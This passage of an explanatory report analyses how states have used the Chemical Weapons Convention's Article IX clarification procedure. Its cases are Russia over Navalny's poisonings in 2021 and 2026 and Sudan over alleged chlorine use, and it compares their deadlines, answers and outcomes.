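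Russia promised to keep the visit confidential but resisted the other conditions. It said Russian law allowed investigators to proceed without Navalny's consent, and that OPCW inspectors had enjoyed immunity in Russia for years. Arias replied that the existing immunities covered inspections but not technical assistance, and that Britain and Germany had both signed separate agreements. On 4 December Russia asked for the visit to take place within a week. Arias answered that a team could leave as soon as Russia met the conditions. On 16 December Russia wrote that the mission no longer seemed relevant.

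Each side blamed the other. In a statement published by the OPCW (2021), Britain accused Russia of setting "impossible conditions". In its own statement of March 2021 (OPCW, 2021), Russia maintained that the state requesting help decides what form the help takes, and that Russia had never withdrawn its request. Paragraph 38(e) sets out no procedure for these visits, so Russia was free to propose one, but the Secretariat could hardly vouch for an analysis it did not control.

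Russia's position also worked against its stated aim of establishing where and when the chemical had entered Navalny's samples. If the Omsk samples were clean, independent laboratories could have confirmed this and supported Russia's theory that the poison appeared only after he left the country. Russia said it no longer trusted the Secretariat's independence, mainly because of a dispute over the OPCW's report on the Douma attack in Syria. But it could still have kept part of each sample and published its own results next to the OPCW's.

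### Russia's own ten-day request to Germany

Russia used paragraph 2 of Article IX a year before the 45 states did. On 23 September 2020 its mission in The Hague gave Germany ten days to hand over test results, "biomaterials, and other clinical samples", according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

Germany replied on 2 October, within the limit. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on Russian-German contacts on the “Alexey Navalny case”* (2021) gives a hostile summary of the reply. Germany apparently cited two meetings with ambassadors and a telephone call between the foreign ministers as proof that the two countries were already consulting. Russia objected that it had asked for the samples and results then too, and that Germany had refused to discuss them. All three conversations were before 23 September, so Germany could not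 have used them to answer a request made that day.

Paragraph 2 obliges a state to provide information, not blood samples, so Germany was entitled to keep the samples. Whether Germany had to give Russia the test results is less clear. Germany had legal reasons for withholding them, including Navalny's right to refuse consent, but Russia had some cause to call the reply unsatisfactory. Russia did not take its complaint to the Council.

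### The four questions

On 5 October 2021, Bulgaria's ambassador told the Council that 45 states would put questions to Russia under paragraph 2 that day. Most were Western, but Japan, Colombia, Honduras and Liberia also took part, according to the statement published by the OPCW (2021). Britain sent the questions through the Secretariat and asked it to circulate them to all States Parties, so this bilateral exchange was public from the start. navalny.wiki's *International Position*, a page by Navalny's team, paraphrases the questions:

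1. What had Russia done about the use of a chemical weapon on its territory?
2. What were the results, and how did Russia explain the OPCW's findings?
3. What else did Russia intend to do?
4. Why did it refuse the standard procedure for cooperating with the OPCW?

*45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny* (Quinn, 2021), a report for the Arms Control Association, quotes the fourth question as asking why Russia had been "unable to accept the standard modalities" for a visit. The report misprints Article IX as Article XI, which covers economic and technological development.

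Bulgaria based the request on Article VII, which requires each State Party to take the measures needed to carry out the Convention at home, including criminal laws against the use of chemical weapons. Russia therefore had to respond to the attack whether the poisoner was a state agent or a private criminal. None of the questions asked whether Russia had poisoned Navalny, so a denial of involvement would not have answered them.

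This approach also matched the evidence that the 45 states had in common. The OPCW team had confirmed the type of poison, but it had no mandate to find out who had used it or where it came from. Some of the 45 governments went further on their own. The United States said in a statement carried by HSToday (2021) that it had concluded FSB agents were responsible. A joint accusation might have attracted fewer signatures, and it would have invited Russia to argue about its guilt instead of its investigation.

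Meier and Kelle saw the wording as a face-saving way out for Russia. Russia could have answered all four questions without admitting that it had ordered an attack, whereas either answer that Johnson offered it in 2018 would have been an admission. But the 45 states also made it easy for Russia to reply with a list of police activities, because they asked what it had done.

### Russia's answer and its counter-questions

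Russia replied on 7 October with a note and 231 pages of enclosures. The OPCW issued the reply as *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021). According to Meier and Kelle, it was a compilation of news articles, parliamentary questions from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland, and correspondence with the OPCW and other governments.

In the same note, Russia invoked paragraph 2 to put questions to Germany, France and Sweden, and gave them until 16 October to answer. It also sent the questions to Britain and the Secretariat. Britain objected that paragraph 2 gives states no right to question the Secretariat. Britain was correct, because the paragraph applies only between States Parties. The Secretariat answered anyway, on 14 October.

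The four governments replied on 18 October, two days after Russia's deadline and eleven days after its note. But the tenth day had been a Sunday, and Russia accepted that the replies were on time. The table lists the five questions that Russia still considered unanswered in November.

| Russia's question | Addressed to | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Who accompanied Navalny on the flight to Berlin, and which agency did they work for? | Germany | No German official was on board |
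| Why did Russia not hear at once about the OPCW team's work in Berlin? | Germany and the Secretariat | Germany said the Convention did not require it to notify other states |
| What was the role of Maria Pevchikh, a colleague of Navalny and a British citizen? | Germany and Britain | Germany said it did not know; Britain cited press reports on her work for Navalny's anti-corruption organisation |
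| Why did a water bottle carry traces of the chemical, and why did Russia not receive the bottle? | Germany and Britain | Germany said the traces matched those in Navalny's samples, and that Russia could investigate without the bottle |
| Why did Russian experts not receive the chemical's formula? | Germany, France, Sweden and the Secretariat | Germany said it had provided enough information; Sweden referred Russia to Germany |

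France added that its own analysis supported the German conclusion, according to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021). France had refused Russia's request for legal assistance because it thought Russia was responsible for first opening a credible inquiry.

### How good were Russia's objections?

Russia called the replies "bereft of substance" in another note, published on 2 November as a second OPCW *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021).

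Russia's best objection was that it had not been given the poison's formula. Germany had referred Russia to the OPCW's report, but had insisted on removing the formula from the version Russia received. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry, Germany's reason was that someone else might make the poison. That was a serious reason not to publish the formula, but a weaker reason to withhold it from Russia if, as Germany's allies believed, Russia already had the agent. Still, Russia did not need the formula to say what its police had done or why it would not send the Omsk samples to the designated laboratories.

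The dispute over evidence was circular. Russia said it could not open a criminal case without the German samples and results. Germany would not release them without Navalny's consent and a Russian criminal case. Navalny withheld consent because Russia had not opened a case. Germany did give Russia some help, as German police questioned Navalny and his wife on Russia's behalf in December 2020.

Russia was in the best position to break this deadlock. It had the Omsk samples and medical records, and its police had seized Navalny's clothes and never returned them. A toxicologist told Maire that laboratories can detect this family of chemicals in properly frozen samples for months or years. An unexplained coma and a foreign government's report of nerve agent would be enough for most police forces to open a case.

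Russia suspected that Pevchikh had bought the bottle in an airport, while Germany said it came from Navalny's hotel room in Tomsk. The bottle mattered less than Russia claimed, because the OPCW never tested it. The designated laboratories tested only blood and urine collected under the OPCW team's supervision, so their finding would stand even if the bottle were a fake.

Russia had a fairer complaint about secrecy. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, wrote in October 2020 that Secretariat officials had told him on 11 September they had received no samples. The OPCW had held Navalny's samples since 6 September. Arias replied that the information given to Russia had always been correct and that confidentiality rules protected Germany's request. If Shulgin quoted the officials accurately, they misled him. They could have kept the visit confidential by declining to comment.

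Another mistake strengthened Russia's suspicions. A draft OPCW annual report of May 2021 gave 20 August 2020 as the date the Secretariat sent its team to Germany. Navalny fell ill that day and did not reach Germany until the 22nd. In a statement to the Council that July, published by the OPCW (2021), Russia took the date as confirmation that people outside the country had planned a "provocation".

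Germany called the date in the draft report a technical error. Shulgin (2021), in *The Navalny Case*, found this hard to believe because so many people check such reports, and complained that the Secretariat had not explained it. But Germany's letter inviting the team is dated 4 September, and the OPCW had published the letter months before the draft appeared. Whoever drafted the report probably put the date of the poisoning where the date of the request or the visit belonged. Conspirators would be unlikely to print the true date in an annual report to 193 governments. The Secretariat could have limited the damage by promptly explaining the error itself.

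### The second round

On 5 November Britain sent Russia another note on behalf of the 45 states, repeating their questions. The Secretariat passed it on four days later, and Russia replied on 15 November, again on time. In that reply, issued as a third OPCW *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), Russia quoted the standard in paragraph 2 and accused the four governments and the Secretariat of failing to meet it. It then repeated its five questions and said it could neither confirm nor rule out a crime without full answers.

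Both sides also took their papers to the United Nations. Russia had circulated its assessment of the four replies in the Security Council by 12 November, according to TASS's *Russia circulates at UNSC its assessment of replies to query*. Britain sent its notes to the presidents of the Security Council and the General Assembly on 18 November, as the UN's *Letter dated 18 November 2021* (2021) records.

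At the Conference on 29 November, Bulgaria spoke for 55 states, ten more than in October. The UK delegation to the OPCW said Russia had "made no attempt" to answer the four questions.

That was an exaggeration. Two days earlier, Shulgin had described Russia's first reply. Police had interviewed 230 people, seized more than 100 items, watched hours of security footage and commissioned at least 20 forensic studies. Specialists had carried out 64 biochemical tests and found no trace of the chemical family that includes novichoks. If this account is accurate, Russia answered the first question and part of the second.

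Russia did not fully answer the second question, because it did not explain how five laboratories could have found a nerve agent that its own specialists had missed. Shulgin hinted at foul play by foreign special services but offered no evidence that anyone had contaminated the samples. On the third question, Russia made any further steps depend on evidence from abroad. On the fourth, it blamed the Secretariat for rejecting a joint study, and gave no reason for finding independent testing unacceptable except its general distrust of the OPCW.

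Russia's reply met the time limit in paragraph 2, but it did not resolve the doubt. In June 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Navalny's right to life by failing to investigate properly, according to navalny.wiki. The Russian inquiry had not explored a political motive or the possible involvement of state agents, and it had not followed up the reported use of a banned chemical weapon. The court was applying human rights law, so its ruling does not establish a breach of Article IX, but it undermines Russia's claim to have given exhaustive answers.

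### Did Russia use the procedure as a shield?

Meier and Kelle argued on 19 October that Russia was "shielding itself with treaty-based clarification procedures" instead of using them to settle the dispute. Russia's view was that it had answered, and that the governments that claimed to have proof were hiding it.

Russia's account has some support. Russia had asked Germany for information under the same paragraph a year earlier and received little. The formula was relevant to a criminal investigation, and being referred from one government to another did not help Russia get it. Paragraph 2 does not prevent a state that receives questions from asking its own.

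But paragraph 2 does not make one state's duty to answer depend on another's, though Russia acted as if it did. Several of Russia's questions, such as those about Pevchikh and the passengers on the plane, had little to do with whether Germany or Britain was complying with the Convention. Russia also held most of the information the 45 states wanted, and Germany could not have told them what the Russian police had done. In the second round, which came after Meier and Kelle wrote, Russia mostly repeated its earlier questions, and this makes their reading more convincing. They overstate only in writing that Russia "rejected" the procedure, because Russia followed its outward form closely enough to claim that it had complied.

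The formal request had some effect. Russia did not answer questions from two UN human rights experts in 2020 or from Maire in October 2021. But it answered the 45 states twice, probably because the Convention obliged it to reply and every member could see whether it had. The states also got a public record of Russia's position, which they could compare with later evidence.

### Why the 45 states did not go to the Council

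After an inadequate answer, any of the 45 states could have sent the questions again through the Council under paragraph 4, without a vote. None seems to have explained publicly why it did not, so the reasons have to be inferred from their situation at the time.

The 45 states had little to gain from asking the same questions a third time through the Council. Britain's notes had already gone to every State Party, so a Council request would have added little publicity. It would also have given Russia another ten days to answer, and after Russia's November reply the states had no reason to expect anything new.

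The later steps would have been difficult. The 45 states held 15 Council seats, and appointing experts might have required 28 votes. Even if appointed, the experts could not have demanded the Omsk samples. To get a special session of the Conference, the states would have needed ten more supporters than had joined Bulgaria's statement in November.

Governments also had to consider the risk that Russia would threaten to leave the Convention. Meier and Kelle pointed out that the United States and Russia had just resumed serious talks on nuclear stability. Both concerns probably mattered somewhat in October 2021, but less after February 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and Western governments imposed far heavier sanctions than any the OPCW could have recommended. By then, though, the Navalny questions were no longer a priority.

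The risk of confrontation only partly explains the choice, since the same governments were already accusing Russia in public and sending their notes to the Security Council. More likely, they thought the exchange had already given them all they could realistically get, a formal answer they could show to be inadequate. Some of them did use paragraph 4 in March 2026, after concluding that a different poison had killed Navalny in prison.

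## What happens when a request goes through the Executive Council?

The Council forwards the questions to the suspected state, which has ten days to answer. The Council then keeps the matter under consideration without judging the answer. Both known requests under paragraph 4 have followed this course, one made in 2025 about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan and the other in 2026 about Navalny's death. As far as the public record shows, neither has led to an expert group, an inspection or a finding.

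The Sudan requests appear to be the first made through the Executive Council. Neither Britain in 2018 nor the 45 states in 2021 used this route, and no earlier request is publicly known. One could still exist, because the Convention requires the Council to tell States Parties about a request, but not the public.

### Three requests about Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. On 24 April 2025, the United States determined under a 1991 US law that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, according to Flatoff's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (2026). The United States publicly accused Sudan on 22 May and announced restrictions on exports and credit, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan asks U.S. for evidence on chemical weapons claim* (2025). A week later, Sudan's army chief and head of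 state, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, set up a national committee to investigate. Its members included the defence ministry and the General Intelligence Service.

In the first clarification request, dated 4 June, Mauritania's embassy in Brussels (2025) asked whether anyone had used or deployed chemical weapons in the war, and whether Sudan possessed any or knew of any on its territory. It also asked what rules would keep the committee's investigation fair, how the committee could be impartial when the foreign ministry had already announced that it did not believe the allegations, when the investigation would finish, and whether independent investigators would take part. Sudan could simply deny the allegations in answer to the questions about chemical weapons, but other governments could compare its answers about the committee with what the committee later did.

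Mauritania offered no evidence of its own and did not need to. It relied on the American finding and on concerns other members had raised at the Council's March session.

Chad's request followed on 11 June and Benin's on 16 June. On 13 June, Guinea-Bissau sent a communication supporting Mauritania and Chad. Paragraph 4 does not provide for supporting letters, but according to the OPCW, the Council's Chairperson, Ambassador Thomas Schieb of Germany, forwarded it to Sudan with the three requests.

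### Did the Council meet its 24-hour limit?

The Chairperson probably did not forward the first two requests within the 24 hours Article IX allows. The OPCW document recording that the Chairperson had forwarded the requests is dated 17 June, 13 days after the date on Mauritania's note, six days after Chad's and one day after Benin's.

The delay may have been shorter than these dates suggest, because the 24 hours run from the time the Council receives a request. Mauritania's note replaced an earlier version, so it may have reached The Hague well after 4 June. Mauritania also asked the Council to "consider" reports about Sudan at its July session, so the Chairperson could at first have taken the note for an agenda proposal. The note also had to be translated from Arabic, but the Convention allows no extra time for translation. The OPCW issued Chad's *Request for Circulation of a Document at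 the 109th Session* (2025) on 17 June as well, and these explanations don't account for the six days in that case. The Council missed the 24-hour limit unless Sudan had received Chad's questions earlier and the OPCW recorded this only later.

Sudan's ten days to reply began only when it received the questions, so any delay in forwarding them did not shorten its time. Mauritania waited the longest, 19 days from the date of its note for an answer that should have taken 12 at most. Chad waited 12 days and Benin seven, since Sudan replied well before its deadline. Article IX gives the asking state no remedy when the Council is late.

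### Why didn't the United States ask?

Mauritania warned that chemical weapons in Sudan threatened the whole region, that terrorist groups could acquire them, and that nobody on the ground could cope with a chemical incident. These fears are easiest to understand in the case of Chad, the only one of the four African countries that borders Sudan. The others are in West Africa.

The United States had less reason to request clarification, because it had already reached its conclusion and wanted Sudan to act on it. In its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, prepared for the Council's March 2026 session, the United States asked Sudan to declare any production facilities and chemical munitions, and to work with the OPCW so that inspectors could verify them and Sudan could destroy them. The United States had been talking directly to Sudanese officials since its finding. Direct talks also let it choose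 which evidence to show them without putting any before the Council.

None of these governments seems to have explained the division of labour, and nothing public shows that Washington encouraged the requests. But the requests did suit Washington, because they put the American accusation on the Council's agenda and Sudan could hardly dismiss questions from other African governments as a Western campaign. Britain also welcomed the bilateral talks in its *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* in October 2025. The drawback of those talks was that the other members could not see what either side had offered or refused.

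### What Sudan answered

Sudan wrote a separate answer to each of the three states. On 23 June the Chairperson sent all three answers to the entire membership, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025). The Convention did not require this, since paragraph 4 obliges the Council to forward an answer only to the state that asked.

Sudan explained its position again when the Council met in July. Its delegation rejected the use of chemical weapons and argued that nobody could handle the allegations objectively without the information behind them, Sudan Tribune reported. The committee would investigate as soon as it received that information, which Washington had said it was willing to provide. Until then, the delegation wanted the Council to let the committee complete its work.

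Sudan's point was fair, since it would be hard to investigate an attack in a country at war without knowing where or when it supposedly happened. But Sudan didn't need American data to say whether its army had chemical weapons, or how the committee would stay independent of the army. Burhan had said in May that the committee was to report "immediately", but six weeks after he set it up, it was still waiting to start.

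The Council noted the requests and the answers, and decided to keep the matter under consideration. It did not say whether the answers were adequate, which under Article IX was for Mauritania, Chad and Benin to decide.

### Chad's further notes

Chad wrote again on 14 July, three days after the session ended, and a third time on 23 July. The OPCW issued the first of these notes two weeks later as Chad's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the 110th Session* (2025).

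The Council apparently did not treat Chad's notes as requests for further clarification. The OPCW's *Report of the 110th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) lists them only as documents circulated to members. It mentions no forwarding to Sudan and no further answer, although the July report recorded both for the original requests. The Council again decided to remain seized of the matter.

Governments also seemed to lose interest. Thirteen delegations spoke about the Sudan requests in July 2025, four in October and three in March 2026. Mauritania, Chad and Benin all spoke in July but not at the next two sessions. By then the exchange was mostly between Sudan and the United States, which had not made a request.

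### Where the Sudan case stood in late 2026

More evidence had appeared by then, but it came from journalists. In November 2025 the broadcaster France 24 published an investigation that, according to Flatoff, found strong evidence that the army had used chlorine as a weapon in 2024. The Washington Post later obtained videos, documents and text messages. It reported that the authorities had allegedly secretly stockpiled chlorine, tested chlorine bombs and drawn up a list of targets, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

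If the documents are genuine, they matter more than the chlorine, because the cylinders could have been stored for an innocent purpose, while a list of targets would show what the army intended to do with them.

In March 2026, nine months after the national committee was formed, Rampling told the Council that Sudan must release the committee's findings "without further delay". Sudan circulated an interim report at the July session. The committee had inspected sites and interviewed people, and had found no evidence to support the allegations "in the locations examined". This is weak support for Sudan's denial, because the committee examined only the places it chose, some two years after the alleged attacks, and chlorine gas disperses quickly. The committee's members also came from the government under suspicion, as Mauritania's questions had implied.

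The US ambassador to the OPCW, Nicole Shampaine, replied that "domestic bureaucratic mechanisms" could not replace independent verification and called on Sudan to give the Secretariat full access. On 20 July the United States added sanctions that barred airlines owned by the Sudanese government from flying to or from the country.

Sudan's foreign ministry rejected the American remarks in a statement carried by allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). It also said it had invited US experts to investigate in Sudan, and complained that Washington had not responded. If that is true, the United States passed up a chance to test its own claim. But an American visit would not have satisfied the other members, and Sudan's friends could easily have rejected a finding by American experts.

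By then Sudan no longer opposed outside verification in principle. It said it was ready to work with the OPCW and that it had never meant the committee to replace the treaty's own procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Sudan could have invited a technical assistance visit at any time, as Britain and Germany had done. The war would have made a visit dangerous in many places, but not all.

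At the Council's October 2026 session, Sudan repeated that it opposed any use of chemical weapons, according to Sputnik's *苏丹重申恪守《禁止化学武器公约》* (2026). On 23 November the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that the OPCW had offered Sudan technical help investigating the reported stockpile. At the same meeting, seventeen months after the requests, the Sudanese delegation was still saying that the committee "had initiated the necessary measures" to check the allegations. The quotation is from a report by Sudan's state news agency, published on allAfrica as *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026), which does not mention Dallafior's offer.

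Sudan had a seat on the Council throughout. It won the seat in the 2024 elections and will lose it in May 2027. On 24 November 2026 the Conference approved five African members for the next term, with Tanzania and Tunisia replacing Sudan and Rwanda (Matiashe, 2026, *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons*). In March the United States warned that it would "revisit" its approach to Sudan's seat if Sudan did not resolve the matter quickly. The allegations may well have counted against Sudan, but Rwanda lost its seat in the same round without facing any, so ordinary rotation could also explain the change.

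### Does the Convention cover a frog's poison?

On 14 February 2026 the foreign ministries of Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine. They based this on national analyses of samples from his body. Unlike in 2020, no OPCW team had vouched for the samples. The Director-General at the time, Fernando Arias, was careful to call epibatidine the toxin "reportedly identified".

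Epibatidine comes from a frog native to South and Central America, which raised the question of whether it fell under the Biological Weapons Convention instead. This mattered because that treaty has no inspectorate like the OPCW's, and the five governments could use Article IX only if the Chemical Weapons Convention applied.

Arias wrote to them on 2 March that it did. According to the OPCW, he told the Council that the Convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people, whatever its origin and however someone made it. The Convention's Schedule 1 lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. Both treaties can apply to the same poisoning, so a government that raises it under one can still use the other.

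This reading is better because an exception for natural poisons would let a state escape the ban by extracting its poison from an animal. Arias could not bind the States Parties to his interpretation, but he gave the five governments a firm basis for their request.

According to Arias, the frog stops producing epibatidine once it leaves its natural environment. He said laboratories have made the chemical since the 1990s in a search for new painkillers, which they gave up because the dose was too hard to control. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, he said, and has little commercial use. If the laboratory results are right, accidental poisoning in an Arctic prison is therefore very hard to imagine. But chemists outside Russia have long been able to make epibatidine, so the choice of poison alone does not show who was responsible.

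### The request of 5 March and Russia's answer

Three days after Arias's letter, the five governments jointly asked the Council under paragraph 4 to obtain clarification from Russia. The Chairperson forwarded the request the same day. He didn't need a meeting or a vote, which suggests the 24-hour limit is easy to meet when everyone is ready for the request.

Russia answered by letter eight days later, on 13 March, and both sides met every deadline. The Chairperson circulated the letter the same day as the OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026).

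Russia answered on 13 March, the last day of the Council's session, which left the other governments almost no time to study the answer. The five governments had filed just in time to get their request onto the agenda, but Russia's ten days ran until 15 March, so it did not have to answer before the session ended. According to the OPCW, eleven delegations, including Russia's, spoke about the request, and the Council decided to remain seized of the matter. The report of the session does not mention Russia's answer.

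The next regular session opened on 7 July, nearly four months later. In the Sudan case, members had the answers 15 days before they met. A state that wants the Council to discuss an answer should therefore file its request at least 12 days before a session, and preferably earlier, so members have time to read the answer.

On 4 May, exactly 60 days after the five governments had filed the request, France sent another note verbale about it. The timing was evidently deliberate, because from that day the governments could ask for a special session of the Conference without claiming that the matter was urgent. They would still have needed 65 supporters, and no special session appears to have followed. As of early December 2026, the Council's only public decision on the request was the one it took in March.

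At the Conference in November, Russia failed to win a seat on the Council. It received only 46 votes and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026), an article by the Ukrainian news agency УНН. This was its fourth defeat in a row, so the request about Navalny can't be the main reason.

### The two cases side by side

The table compares what happened against the time limits in Article IX. Where three dates are listed for Sudan, they refer to Mauritania, Chad and Benin, in that order.

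| Step | Time limit | Sudan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date on the request | None | 4, 11 and 16 June 2025 | 5 March 2026 |
| Council forwards it | 24 hours after receipt | 17 June, after 13, 6 and 1 days | 5 March, the same day |
| Suspected state answers | 10 days after receipt | By 23 June, after 6 days at most if it received the questions on 17 June | 13 March, after 8 days |
| Council passes on the answer | 24 hours after receipt | 23 June; the date of receipt is not public | 13 March, the same day |
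| Asking state follows up | None | Chad's notes of 14 and 23 July | France's note of 4 May |
| Expert group or special session of the Council | None | None known | None known |
| The 60 days end | Fixed by the date of the request | 3, 10 and 15 August | 4 May |
| Council's recorded decision | None | Remain seized, July and October 2025 | Remain seized, March 2026 |

Both suspected states answered on time. The likely breach was the Council's own, when it forwarded the first requests about Sudan.

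The two states also differed in their status on the Council. Sudan was a member, and the three states that questioned it attended as observers. Russia was an observer, but three of its accusers, Britain, France and Germany, were members. Sudan could therefore have voted on its own case, and those three could have voted on their case against Russia. The Council took the same decision in both cases and recorded no vote, so membership made no visible difference.

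### What does it mean to remain seized?

When the Council decides to remain seized of a matter, it keeps the right to return to that matter later. The decision does not establish that the suspected state has broken the treaty, or that its answer was adequate. It requires nothing of that state and sets no deadline for the Council to decide anything. The requesting states keep all their rights under Article IX.

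The Council uses the same words in very different situations. It has also declared itself determined to remain seized of the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, but in that case it reaffirms Japan's obligation to destroy them all, urges Japan to make the fullest possible effort and receives regular progress reports. Japan had reported destroying 133,659 of the 163,714 declared items by the end of August 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025). Inspectors check the work and made 14 visits in 2025.

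For Sudan and Russia, the Council decided only to "remain seized", meaning it would keep considering the matter. It did not require either state to act, and it did not say what would end its consideration. The Council went further for Syria in 2016, placing the chemical weapons programme on the agenda of every future session until it could determine that nothing was left.

The decision still had some value. Sudan had to defend itself at session after session, and its committee's interim report reached the whole Council in July 2026. Sudan would have had less reason to produce even that if the matter had not been open. Keeping the case open also saves governments from starting again if new evidence appears, as it did in the Washington Post.

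Leaving the case open is an easy decision for the Council. Members who believe the accusation can say that the case isn't closed, and those who doubt it can say that nobody has found a violation. Because the Council prefers consensus, this is often the most that members can agree on. It also gives a guilty state time. Sudan asked the Council in July 2025 to wait for its committee, and in effect the Council did.

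### Why the Secretariat waits for a request

The Secretariat has the scientists, laboratories and inspectors that most governments lack, but it can't send staff to Sudan or Russia on its own authority. In March 2026 Arias told the Council that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative in situations such as this" and that the matter was up to the States Parties.

The Convention gives governments, not the Secretariat, the right to start an investigation. The Secretariat can raise doubts from its own verification work, but in Sudan it had no declared weapons programme to verify. It followed the allegations mainly through its Situation Centre, which monitors events from The Hague.

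The Secretariat can still write to a government without being asked. After attacks near a declared site in Iran in June 2025, it sent Iran a note verbale asking about damage and possible leaks. But it could only ask for a reply "as early as is feasible", and Iran had not replied 12 days later. Sudan, which had a legal deadline, answered the Council in about half that time.

Syria is an exception, because in 2018 the Conference instructed the Secretariat to identify who had carried out chemical attacks there. The same decision praised independent investigations in general. Arias read this as a statement of principle and told the Council that its members or the Conference would have to approve any similar arrangement for another country. When Ukraine asked him in July 2025 to take steps towards an independent mechanism to investigate attacks on its territory, the Secretariat advised it to approach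 the other States Parties.

Britain took a broader view, arguing in October 2025 that the Secretariat could identify those responsible for attacks in Ukraine under its existing mandates, and should do so quickly. The 2018 decision does let the Secretariat offer expertise to a state investigating a possible attack on its own territory, if the state asks. By March 2026 Britain was welcoming a plan to support Ukraine's investigators in this way. This arrangement suits a victim that wants the truth to come out, but in Sudan and Russia the government that would have to ask for help is the one under suspicion.

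Even within these limits, governments could have given the Secretariat more information. Arias said in July 2025 that it had not received any "sufficiently substantiated elements" about the allegations in Sudan. In March 2026 he said the same about requests for further action. The United States had been confident enough in its evidence to impose sanctions, but there is no public sign that it gave that evidence to the Secretariat, which could not collect its own. In November 2026, 19 months after the American finding, Dallafior was still appealing to governments with information about Sudan to share it.

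## Why do states usually avoid the formal procedure?

Governments mostly avoid formal clarification requests because they have easier ways to settle small doubts and stronger ways to respond to serious ones. If they think a state has made an honest mistake in a declaration, they can ask about it privately. If they suspect an attack, they can accuse the state in public, impose sanctions or have OPCW experts analyse samples. The evidence for this is uneven, because officials have seldom explained their choices and successful private talks leave little public record.

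### Private questions

Britain's *Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the Convention's first review conference, gives an unusually full official account of private questioning. Any State Party can ask to see the others' declarations, so a government can look for mismatches itself. For example, a state might declare that it once received chemical weapons from a supplier that never declared sending them. Britain had sent written questions to several States Parties about possible omissions and anomalies of this kind.

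The states generally replied in writing, and most then held talks with Britain. Some corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit the facility in question. Britain settled some of its concerns this way. In other cases accurate information about past activities no longer existed, and Britain accepted that it could never be completely sure. It gave no figures for these outcomes.

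Britain considered these exchanges consultations under Article IX, but it kept them "informal, bilateral and confidential". It did not formally invoke the article, which would have started the ten-day limit. If a state refused to cooperate, Britain might send a formal request, go to the Council or, as a last resort, ask for a challenge inspection.

The United States has a similar policy. The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10)(C) Annual Report on Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) says that diplomats should usually make the first attempt to resolve concerns that come from declarations or inspection results. It lists a challenge inspection as the next step and does not mention a formal clarification request. When the Senate approved the Convention in 1997, it required the president to report every year on challenge inspections, public criticism and high-level meetings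 aimed at states that were not complying, but not on clarification requests.

The U.S. State Department's *Condition (10) (C) Report* (2011) describes how talks with six countries stood at the end of 2010.

| Country | Talks with the United States | Result by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| China | From 1998 | The United States accepted China's account of its past production; a newer question about a drug factory was open |
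| Denmark | 2010, after Denmark reported its own problem | The United States praised Denmark's openness; the legal question was still under study |
| Iran | 2001 and 2004 | No issue completely resolved |
| Iraq | Continuing | Iraq had not finished its plan for destroying old weapons |
| Libya | From March 2003 | Libya had disclosed a weapons programme, joined the Convention and begun destroying its stockpile |
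| Russia | 2002, 2003 and 2006 | Doubts remained, and Russia had not agreed to resume expert talks |

Denmark's problem was an honest mistake. A drug company had made nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, as an intermediate in making a painkiller for children with cancer. It had exceeded the limits on quantity and reactor size, so its factory arguably met the Convention's definition of a chemical weapons production facility. Denmark discovered this while preparing its annual declaration and told the Secretariat in May 2010. It ordered the company to stop production and brought two of the company's experts to The Hague to answer other delegations' questions, so a formal request would have added nothing.

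The United States had been discussing China's declaration with Beijing for much longer, about twelve years. The 2011 report does not make clear how much the talks, rather than other information, helped settle the matter.

Private talks can also include visits. In October and December 2003, Libyan officials showed visiting American and British experts secret facilities and a large quantity of mustard agent. Article IX did not apply, because Libya joined the Convention only in 2004.

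### Public accusations and sanctions

The United States had no further talks with Iran about the Convention between 2004 and the end of 2018. In November 2018 it certified that Iran was violating the treaty, and it repeated the accusation at a review conference in The Hague. The Arms Control Association's *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* reports that no other country there voiced concern about Iran's compliance, and describes the basis for some of the American claims as unclear.

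One of those claims was well suited to a formal request. In 2011 Libya's new authorities found 517 artillery shells and eight bombs filled with mustard agent. The United States believed that Iran had supplied them in 1987 and never declared the transfer, and it published photographs of the Persian markings on the shell cases. In 2012 the Secretariat invited all States Parties to share what they knew about the weapons, but Iran had no duty to reply and did not declare any transfer. A clarification request would have obliged Iran to explain the shells within ten days, and the United States would have revealed little that it was not willing to publish. Even if Iran had denied the transfer, its denial would have been on record.

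The United States took a similar course with Myanmar. In February 2019 it began private talks about a mustard programme it believed Myanmar had run in the 1980s, and then publicly urged the country to declare it, according to a US statement, *Strengthening the CWC and Raising the Cost of Non-Compliance*. The concern was still open in 2023, as Chalmers and Wingo (2024) note in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a comparison of consultation procedures in several treaties for the London research organisation VERTIC.

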